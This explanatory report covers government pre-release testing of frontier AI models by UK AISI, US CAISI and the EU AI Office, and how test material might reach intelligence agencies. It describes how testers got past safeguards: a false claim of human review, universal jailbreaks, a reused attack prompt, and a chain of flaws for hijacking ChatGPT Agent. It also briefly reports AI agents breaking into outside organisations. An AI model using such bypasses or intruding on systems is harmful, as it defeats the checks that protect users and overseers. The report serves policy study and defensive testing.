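# Foreign governments' access to AI models before release, and the fear that secrets will reach intelligence services

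## What is pre-deployment testing, and which governments do it?

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model by outsiders before its developer releases it. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers run their own tests, and some also bring in independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Governments have also tested models before release since late 2023. Britain and the United States each have a public body whose technical staff examine new models under agreements with the developers. The European Union has a regulator with legal powers to run evaluations.

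Most of the leading developers are American, so when the US government tests a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it is testing a domestic product. Any other government has to ask a foreign company for access to an unreleased model.

### What government testers look for

Government testers concentrate on serious harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the first year of Britain's testing body, lists four areas of work:

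- misuse, above all whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon;
- autonomy, i.e. whether a model can carry out long series of actions in ways that limit human oversight;
- effects on society, such as how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs;
- safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

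Testing methods vary in how much work they take. In the simplest, testers put prepared questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. To test cyber skills, they often set "capture the flag" tasks, where the model must find something hidden on a target computer. Specialists also probe the model by hand. The slowest studies compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as a search engine, because the main concern is whether the model makes an attacker more capable.

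Cyber risk became much less theoretical in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model named Mythos and kept it from the public. In a speech to the CYBERUK conference, the UK's security minister described a model that had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers (UK government, 2026). Some had gone unnoticed for more than twenty years. Such a model would help intruders as much as it helps defenders patch their systems.

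Testing before release gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers got harmful content past the company's early filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also built a "universal jailbreak", a general method of bypassing the safeguards, which led Anthropic to redesign that part of its system.

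Pre-deployment testing also gives the state more time. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Ministers could then advise companies using the government's own evidence instead of the developer's.

There is also a technical reason to test a model before its public release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released model can hide what it can do, and that usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials for a reliable result.

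Pre-deployment testing does not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for testers to give that assurance with confidence. Government staff can add knowledge that companies lack, including classified information about who might misuse a model and how.

### The levels of access

How much a tester can discover depends on evaluation access, meaning what the developer allows the tester to use or see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time available. For the question of secrecy, it is simpler to rank the main forms of access in a single order, starting with what any customer has.

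At the first level, which specialists call "black-box" access, the tester writes prompts and reads the answers. This is enough to find obvious dangers and many jailbreaks, and it exposes little of the developer's property. But the tester can't tell from a poor answer alone whether the model lacks the ability or is holding back.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards removes much of that doubt. The developer either supplies a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switches off the filters around the normal one. The tester can then estimate the most an attacker could get from the model if every safeguard failed. The AI Security Institute regards this kind of access as essential, and also wants to be able to fine-tune models, meaning train them further on data it chooses. Access to models with reduced safeguards is riskier, though the technical labels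 do not show this. Charnock and colleagues class a helpful-only model as black-box access because the tester cannot see its inner workings, but they note that a malicious evaluator could use one to assist a cyberattack.

Testers also get details of the safeguards, including how the filters work, what they block and at what threshold. Some testers see the score a filter gives each attempt, so they can adjust an attack step by step and find weaknesses much faster. The same details would help anyone who wanted to attack the product after release.

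The fourth level is internal documents, which can include the developer's own test results, records of known vulnerabilities and descriptions of the training data. A tester can use them to check the company's safety claims and to see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. As a partial substitute, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A tester can learn far more from full documents, but a competitor could also use those on training to learn how the company builds its models.

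The last level is access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A tester who can work with the weights can observe and alter the calculations inside the model, and may uncover dangerous behaviour that no prompt brings out. The developer can allow this without handing over a copy, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers examine the model through a controlled interface, or by inviting testers to its offices. Some risk remains even then. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

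### What governments have received

The fullest public accounts concern Britain and the United States, and they show access well beyond ordinary queries. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company listed what it had given the British testers for work on biological misuse:

- helpful-only models;
- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards;
- internal policy guidance;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users.

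It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave both governments' testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They also received the design of its safeguards, reports on them, documented vulnerabilities and live filter scores.

That covers the first three levels and part of the fourth. The documents on both lists cover safeguards and misuse policy, not how the companies train their models, and neither list includes the weights. A leak of this material would mainly have exposed the companies' defences. That would have been serious, but it would not have let anyone rebuild the model.

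Both companies had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of safeguards. Outside testers usually get less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

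Time often limits evaluators more than access does. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, external evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. The institute estimates that its lightest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that its deepest tests take several weeks.

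### The three main bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. In July 2026 it moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its stated mission includes sharing findings with allies. It is not a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though AISI had found ways round its safeguards, and called for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever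 necessary", which leaves open whether the government will seek such a power.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It too works through voluntary agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government may take part.

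The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Unlike the other two, it can compel companies to cooperate. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It has begun to use its powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews reporting, describes requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

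Voluntary and compulsory access lead to different kinds of testing. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to share a model, which version to share and for how long, and it can exclude the tester next time. But the tester may get help that would be hard to require by law. For example, OpenAI built special configurations for AISI, and the two teams met about once a week. A regulator does not depend on the developer's goodwill, but a company that receives a legal demand has every reason to supply only what the law requires.

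### Why this usually means foreign access

All five companies with CAISI agreements are American or, in the case of London-based Google DeepMind, belong to an American group. AISI's most important work therefore depends on companies outside British jurisdiction. Other governments have had much less access. The Star reported that in April 2026 AISI was the only non-American government body with access to Mythos for safety testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access to the later Mythos 5 until three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

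A government that cannot get early access can still study models whose weights are public, without anyone's permission. The AI Security Institute also does this, and found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such tests help show what many people can already do, but they don't show what new capabilities the next closed model will have.

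### A request from London or Brussels

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The company declined to submit the model to AISI, though it gave similar US organisations access for testing, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Around the same time, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until US officials had checked them, but it dropped the request in October (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

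Suppose the next such model is nearly ready, and AISI asks for three weeks with a version that has no safeguards, plus a description of the filters. AISI's testers have found real flaws before, and the company could fix new ones before criminals discover them. But the testers work for a government that also has intelligence agencies. On Mythos, ministers drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Britain also belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the request comes from the EU instead, the company may face a regulator that can insist on access. In either case, the company's own government may object. The company has to decide whether to share the model before release and, if so, what level of access to allow.

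## How have the United States and Britain tested models together?

AI companies had already given the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, some access to their models when the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met the main AI companies to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Each government would see to external testing of the models developed in its own country, and would work with like-minded governments "as appropriate". Governments also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so securely. The text did not oblige American companies to show Britain unreleased models.

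British ministers described a firmer promise in a statement to Parliament, welcoming the companies' commitments to let the new AI Safety Institute test frontier models before deployment. The UK government, as chair of the summit, also recorded an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

### A slow start

By April 2024 little seemed to have come of this. According to Politico reporting summarised in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before release; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute any time to test it.

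The companies gave several reasons:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of pre-deployment testing but called it "very difficult to implement";
- Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules;
- sources at other developers feared that trade secrets would leak, or that testing would delay releases.

None of these reasons concerned intelligence services. The secrets that developers worried about in 2024 were commercial ones.

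It isn't clear that the companies broke a promise. In the newsletter's comments, one reader suggested that the only agreement was the text of the Bletchley session, which contains no specific commitments. Another thought the companies had probably made an informal agreement, because they hadn't denied it when Politico asked. On that view, they went against the spirit of a promise whose details nobody had settled.

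UK AISI gave a more positive account in 2024, reporting that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since the Bletchley summit. This is compatible with the newsletter's account if the model came from Google DeepMind.

### The agreements of 2024

On 1 April 2024 the British and US governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to:

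- develop a shared approach to testing, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- do technical research together and explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across all their activities, subject to national laws and to contracts.

The memorandum did not give either institute access to anyone's models. The promised joint test would use a model that was already public, so no developer had to hand anything over. Under the condition about contracts, a company could use its agreement with one institute to restrict what that institute passed to the other.

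On 29 August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration with" its British partner, AISI. But AISI still needed its own agreements with the companies to obtain the models, and both companies have since confirmed that they have separate agreements with the two institutes.

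### An exercise on a public model

The two institutes also belong to a network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights were already public. According to NIST, they used three public question sets, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages.

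The members wanted to find out how several countries could run the same tests and compare results, and their technical staff met weekly to work this out. The members expected to learn little about Llama, and acknowledged that models were probably already scoring near the maximum on some of these questions.

Testing a public model avoids most of the confidentiality problem, because each institute can run its own copy and no tester sees anything the developer has kept back. This is enough for work on shared methods. But institutes that test only public models cannot warn developers before release.

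### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Before the Llama exercise ended, AISI and CAISI had already tested an unreleased model together, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company launched on 22 October 2024. The institutes, then called UK AISI and US AISI, published the results in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and a report on OpenAI's o1 model in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

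The American and British institutes each ran their own tests on their own tasks, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They gave the developer their first results before release, so the company had a chance to respond.

To test cyber skills, CAISI used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. AISI used 47 challenges, including 15 public ones and 32 private ones it had developed itself. AISI's experts rated each task by the skill it required, with levels such as "technical non-expert" (for example, a software engineer who knows little about security) and "apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience). Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

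CAISI measured skill in AI development with nine tasks in which the model had to improve a machine-learning system. It scored the unimproved system as 0% and the best human result as 100%. AISI used 14 groups of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, just over half of them adapted from METR's.

The table shows the main scores from the two reports' summaries, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. For Sonnet, the institutes chose comparison models from GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and Sonnet's predecessor. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet.

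| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: Cybench | CAISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber: technical non-expert level | AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber: apprentice level | AISI | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning systems | CAISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

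Two of these figures are uncertain because the detailed results differ from the summaries. The best model that Sonnet was compared with scored 48% at improving machine-learning systems according to the summary, but 46% according to the results table. The summary gives o1's success rate at apprentice level as 46%, but the results section gives 36%, which would put o1 behind Sonnet.

The US and British cyber tests of o1 gave conflicting results. On CAISI's tasks, o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could. On AISI's easier tasks, it did worse than the upgraded Sonnet. Someone with only the US results would have seen a clear advance in hacking skill that did not appear in the British results.

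The differences are small in absolute terms, though. AISI had only 14 apprentice-level tasks when it tested Sonnet, so the seven-point gap between Sonnet and its predecessor amounts to one task. Sonnet's shortfall on Cybench was also one task, which the institutes considered smaller than the measurement error. When CAISI retested the same Sonnet on Cybench for the o1 report, the score rose from 32.5% to 35%.

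A model's training data may include a public challenge and its solution, in which case a good score proves little. AISI could check for this with its private tasks, which CAISI could not do with public ones. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, which could mean that it had trained on some of the public solutions, but AISI had too few tasks to be sure. AISI staff also gave Sonnet manual help with some challenges it had failed, to see how much it needed. In a difficult task with three vulnerabilities, Sonnet consistently found two. It showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, which was cryptographic, even with extra hints.

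#### Biology

Both institutes tested biological capabilities, but AISI did not publish its findings on either model. CAISI used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research with a baseline from PhD-level experts. Sonnet matched the experts at reading tables and slightly outperformed them at analysing DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. It was well behind them at planning cloning experiments, correcting laboratory protocols and interpreting figures.

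The o1 model also matched the experts on tables. On cloning, it reached their level only when CAISI took its most frequent answer from twenty attempts. CAISI rewrote some sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, although many wrong answers were off by only one.

CAISI remained uncertain how o1's scores would translate into real danger, and its questions covered ordinary research skills, not knowledge of weapons.

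#### Safeguards

The institutes also tested whether Sonnet would refuse harmful requests, and shared materials for these tests. AISI took an attack prompt it had written for the older Sonnet, based on a publicly known technique, and used it unchanged on the new model. Sonnet complied with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests at the first attempt, and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. AISI also tried a private set of requests for help with crime, developed in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The model complied with 71.8% of those at the first attempt.

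CAISI used the same British prompt, another attack that AISI had modified, and two attacks it chose itself. For this first joint test, it had access to a non-public, helpful-only version of Sonnet, which it used to grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5 because a normal model might have refused to read the material. At least half the answers scored 4 or 5 under each of the four attacks, compared with 98% scoring 1 without an attack.

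Both institutes concluded that a determined attacker could get past the safeguards, as earlier researchers had found with other public models. Because the institutes shared attacks, their results do not fully confirm each other. But sharing gave CAISI tested attacks that it would otherwise have had to develop during a short period of access.

#### Limits of the joint tests

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement that either model was safe or fit for release. They also gave reasons why the scores might understate what users could achieve:

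- they had limited time, and users would go on finding better techniques after release;
- they spent much less on each task than a human would have cost;
- they tried few designs for the software that lets a model use tools;
- the early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, which the testers could only partly correct.

That version of o1 also lacked some of the protections planned for the public product, and the institutes published no tests of its safeguards. AISI added that it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

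America's signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, took part in the o1 test. Its specialists and others from the US government's cybersecurity agency read transcripts from o1 and the comparison models. They advised CAISI on how realistic the tasks were and how useful the models might be in real operations.

### Attacking the safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the institutes did more work on the defences around models. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" and research in partnership with the AI Security Institute (AISI), but leaves the specifics to the developers' accounts. AISI also left the specifics to the developers.

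CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand the system's design. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Its staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the full attack worked about half the time.

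An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. This was a success for government testing, but CAISI found the flaws in a product already in use, so early access helped only indirectly.

AISI worked on a different problem: whether people could get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. They led to several kinds of repair:

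- OpenAI changed the product where harmful material could enter or leave without triggering its moderation system;
- it corrected faults in how it enforced its policies;
- it gave some of its filters further training;
- it used AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve and measure its monitoring.

By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal jailbreak now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account before they finished.

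With the special access described earlier, AISI could find weaknesses faster than an ordinary attacker could. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without that access. The number of reports is therefore a better measure of how thorough the testing was than of how exposed the public product had been.

Anthropic gave both institutes successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, to test on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The false claim of human review and the universal jailbreak described earlier came out of this collaboration. Anthropic presents them as shared results, so it is hard to tell what either institute would have missed on its own.

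OpenAI concluded that continuing work with an institute can be more valuable than a single test before each launch, and the history supports this. In 2024 the institutes had access for a short period and mainly gave developers scores. In 2025 AISI could report a weakness, wait for the fix and then test it. Continuing work also requires the developer to share more, and for longer.

### More companies in 2026

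In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies with testing agreements. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that both CAISI and AISI would test their models before release. All three had taken part in the Bletchley session two and a half years earlier.

The British side of the arrangements is clearest for Microsoft, which agreed to work with AISI on ways of evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them, and to study with it how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. Microsoft would work with the Americans to develop more systematic methods of attacking AI systems, including shared datasets and procedures. It also planned to exchange testing methods with other countries' institutes through the international network.

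Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued that companies cannot test for national security risks alone because only bodies like CAISI and AISI, and the agencies they work with, have the necessary expertise. Meta's spokesperson took a very different position in 2024, and Meta is not among the five companies with CAISI agreements.

Less detail is available about what AISI will receive from Google DeepMind and xAI. The wording of the 2024 agreements made clear that an agreement with the US institute does not by itself establish British access. Established access can also stop. The pre-release tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were interrupted in September 2026 but have since resumed.

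### What does a second government add?

The AI Security Institute argues that having many testers improves evaluation science because each approaches the problem from a different angle. The o1 results give this some support. If CAISI had tested alone, nobody would have known that the apparent advance in hacking skill did not appear on another set of tasks. But the additional tasks did not have to come from another government. CAISI could have commissioned more itself, and a private evaluator such as METR could have supplied some.

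The safeguards work is better evidence. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that AISI reported, and CAISI's published findings from the same period concerned different ones. OpenAI might still have learned of the weaknesses AISI reported without its help, since it also ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, with more than 5,000 hours of work. OpenAI has not published a comparison of what each group found, so outsiders cannot tell how many weaknesses only AISI found.

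Government testers should have their greatest advantage in tests that use classified knowledge, but they are least likely to publish those results. AISI's biology findings on Sonnet and o1 might provide the best argument for British testing, or might merely repeat what CAISI found. The public can't judge which, although the two institutes and the developers can.

Developers could publish more informative evidence without revealing secrets. For each serious flaw, a developer could state who found it, who else had examined the same component, and whether it was fixed before release, while leaving out the method of attack. Mythos 5.1, which American organisations tested without AISI, could provide a direct comparison. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still uncover problems. If AISI examines the same version and finds a serious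 flaw that the American testers missed, that would show what a second government can add.

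## What could a foreign intelligence service gain from a test?

During a test, the developer gives evaluators some of its secrets, and the evaluators create others, such as test scores and working jailbreaks. The table lists six things that could leak. The lifetimes are estimates, because they depend on how quickly rivals catch up and companies fix faults.

| What could leak | Who would want it | How long it stays valuable | Which testers see it |
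|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | States and companies that want the model without the developer's control | Months as a lead over rivals, years as a working tool | Only testers with access to the weights, who may not get a copy |
| Training methods | Rival developers, and governments that want models of their own | Perhaps a year or more, unless others publish or rediscover them | Testers who receive internal documents on training |
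| Release plans | Rivals, investors, and agencies that want early warning | Until launch, usually a matter of weeks | All testers |
| Ways around safeguards | Criminals, and agencies that want to misuse the model or attack its users | Until the developer fixes them, sometimes longer | All testers, but those with details of the safeguards find more |
| Measured capabilities | Defence planners, hacking units and rivals | Until someone publishes similar results | All testers, most accurately with reduced safeguards |
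| Software flaws that the model finds | Hacking units and criminals | Until the software's maker issues a fix and users install it | Testers who run the model on real software |

A foreign intelligence service would gain the most from obtaining the model's weights. With its own copy, it could run the model without filters or monitoring and train it further to stop refusing requests. Its lead over everyone else might last only months, because the best models with public weights are not far behind, but the copy would still work after that. The published evidence suggests that AISI's testers did not have the weights and so could not have leaked them.

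Governments as well as companies may want to know how a model was made. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a coalition of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. A developer could reasonably worry about testers whose government wants such a project to succeed. The published evidence is again reassuring, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports giving testers documents about training.

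The lifetime of a jailbreak is hard to predict. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a day, but AISI's attack on an earlier Claude model still worked on the next one. The ChatGPT Agent flaws would have been more useful to a spy than an ordinary jailbreak, because they could give an attacker access to other people's accounts.

Test results are useful to an agency mainly as early warning. The Star reported AISI's finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. An agency that knew this before release could warn likely victims or plan its own use of the model. AISI published its findings on Mythos within a week of the announcement, so any advance notice soon lost its value. AISI's unpublished biology results could stay sensitive for much longer.

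Software flaws are a special case because they are in other companies' products. Most published cyber tests would not reveal new ones, because capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks contain flaws that the testers planted or already knew about. A model can find new flaws when someone runs it on real software. A ProPublica article that Techdirt republished in August 2026 described a Microsoft presentation on the bugs Mythos had found in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. They included 90 "critical" bugs and 141 "important" ones in April alone. A tester with the same model could have started a similar list, even if Anthropic had disclosed nothing else.

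Once a model is on sale, an intelligence agency can buy access like any other customer. Testing the model before release could give the agency a head start and access to a version with weaker safeguards. If the developer limits the model to approved partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the head start can last for months.

### From evaluator to agency

An intelligence service would not necessarily have to steal anything from an evaluator. Government staff could pass material on in several ways:

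- people move between the testing body and an agency, on secondment or for a new job, and take their knowledge with them;
- evaluators and agency specialists work on the same model in a classified facility;
- one public body gives information to another under a legal power to do so, a matter for the next section;
- the evaluator or the agency shares its findings with an allied government, which may share them further.

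In Britain, AISI has had links with GCHQ from the beginning. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the advisory board of AISI's forerunner in 2023, BusinessCloud reported. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, later became AISI's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that this would strengthen the institute's partnerships with intelligence agencies. His official biography, *Interim Director*, describes his earlier work as understanding AI threats and speeding up AI adoption. GCHQ therefore has reasons to be interested in new models other than defending the country against them.

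In August 2026 Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser and company founder, replaced him. Beaumont still knows what he learned from running an institute that tests unreleased American models. However, the announcement gives no reason to think that he took confidential material with him, and there is nothing improper about an official returning to his old employer.

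AISI also works with these organisations day to day. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government committed it to partnerships with the "national security community" and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and said it would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI, Dstl and the NCSC are also among the partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, along with GCHQ itself and two universities. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* reports that the laboratory started with £8 million of public money and would look for foreign partners first in the Five Eyes and NATO. The laboratory's stated purpose is research, and membership does not imply access to the unreleased models that AISI tests.

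Cyber findings would most likely reach an intelligence service through the NCSC. It advises companies and the public on defence, so AISI has good reason to tell it about a dangerous model or a serious flaw. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also spies and could use the information for attack.

The American arrangement is more formal. In November 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from:

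- the National Security Agency (NSA) and other parts of the Department of Defense;
- ten national laboratories and the department that owns them, Energy;
- the federal cybersecurity agency and its parent department, Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop tests together, assess national security risks and attack models to find their weaknesses. NSA specialists had also read transcripts from the o1 test. This is better evidence of an intelligence agency handling test material than the public evidence about GCHQ, which concerns appointments and partnerships.

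CAISI would be a foreign evaluator for a French or Chinese developer, and the NSA's seat on the taskforce would raise the same worry that GCHQ raises for Americans. Private testers may not be entirely separate from the security world either. RUSI observes that some have begun to orient their work towards it so that they can develop methods alongside government institutes.

### What the Five Eyes agreed to share

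The Five Eyes alliance grew out of UKUSA, a secret agreement that British and American signals intelligence authorities made in 1946. According to the NSA, they extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes the original text, under which each side would supply its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine".

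The exceptions are clearer in the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a declassified file that contains a revision from October 1956. Officials of the NSA and GCHQ had informally agreed the new wording, which their superiors still had to approve. It set these conditions:

- a country could hold back intercepted messages, or intelligence drawn from them, only if the other agreed;
- it could withhold a method or technique on its own decision, when its "special interests" required this, but had to notify the other and describe what it was withholding;
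- it needed the other's agreement before dealing with outside countries on the subject;
- it needed the other's consent, case by case, before giving intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

Both countries intended to keep exceptions to "the absolute minimum". The condition on commercial use allowed either country to use intelligence for business if the other consented.

Partners also rely on originator control, the rule that a country may not pass on shared intelligence without the consent of the country that supplied it. The British government defended this "control principle" in the case of Binyam Mohamed, who said that British authorities had been involved in his ill-treatment while the United States held him. According to Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010), the Court of Appeal accepted that the principle was integral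 to intelligence sharing, but the government still had to publish seven paragraphs of the disputed material because an American court had already made disclosures on the subject.

Originator control would limit what Washington could do with British intelligence, though a court might still order its release. The rule would also protect the government that wrote a report rather than the developer whose model was tested. If GCHQ wrote a report based on AISI's tests and sent it to the NSA, Britain would be the originator. Under the rule, British officials could then let Australia see the report without asking the developer.

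### Does this cover a company's test data?

Read literally, UKUSA does not cover most of what AISI learns from a developer. The agreement concerned communications intelligence, which the 1956 revision defined as the product of intercepting and studying foreign communications. A developer that submits a model for testing gives AISI the information directly, so nothing is intercepted. The agreement was also between the two countries' signals intelligence boards, and AISI is not a signals intelligence body.

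The same revision's definition of a "foreign country" excludes the United States and the Commonwealth. An American developer's emails would therefore seem to fall outside the automatic exchange even if GCHQ intercepted them, although the censors removed part of the definition of foreign communications. Newsday describes the 1946 agreement as a deal between Britain and the United States not to spy on each other. The 1956 definitions are consistent with that, but they cover what the partners must share and do not prohibit them from collecting other communications.

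Software flaws may be different, because the two countries also agreed to exchange "collateral material", meaning anything else that would help them collect or produce communications intelligence, as long as sharing it did not harm national interests. A flaw in a telephone network or a messaging app fits that description well. If AISI's testers found one and GCHQ learned of it, the 1956 text would give GCHQ a reason to tell the NSA. If GCHQ then used the flaw to intercept messages, the provision on methods and techniques could apply too.

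Governments have other ways to share test results. In a 1950 policy reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*, Britain and the United States agreed on a "full and frank interchange" of classified military information and intelligence. Either country could exclude a new field by notifying the other. A similar arrangement today could cover a test result that one of the governments had classified. UK AISI can share general findings without an intelligence channel, because it considers informing allied governments about new capabilities and risks part of its work. Under its 2024 memorandum with the American institute, its contracts with companies can limit what it shares.

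The governments have not published UKUSA's current terms, and the 1956 revision was written for radio and telegraph traffic. Neither that revision nor the 2024 memorandum specifies whether a company's contract still applies once an intelligence agency has the data, or whether anyone must tell the company about the transfer. A developer would have to settle both questions in its own agreement with AISI.

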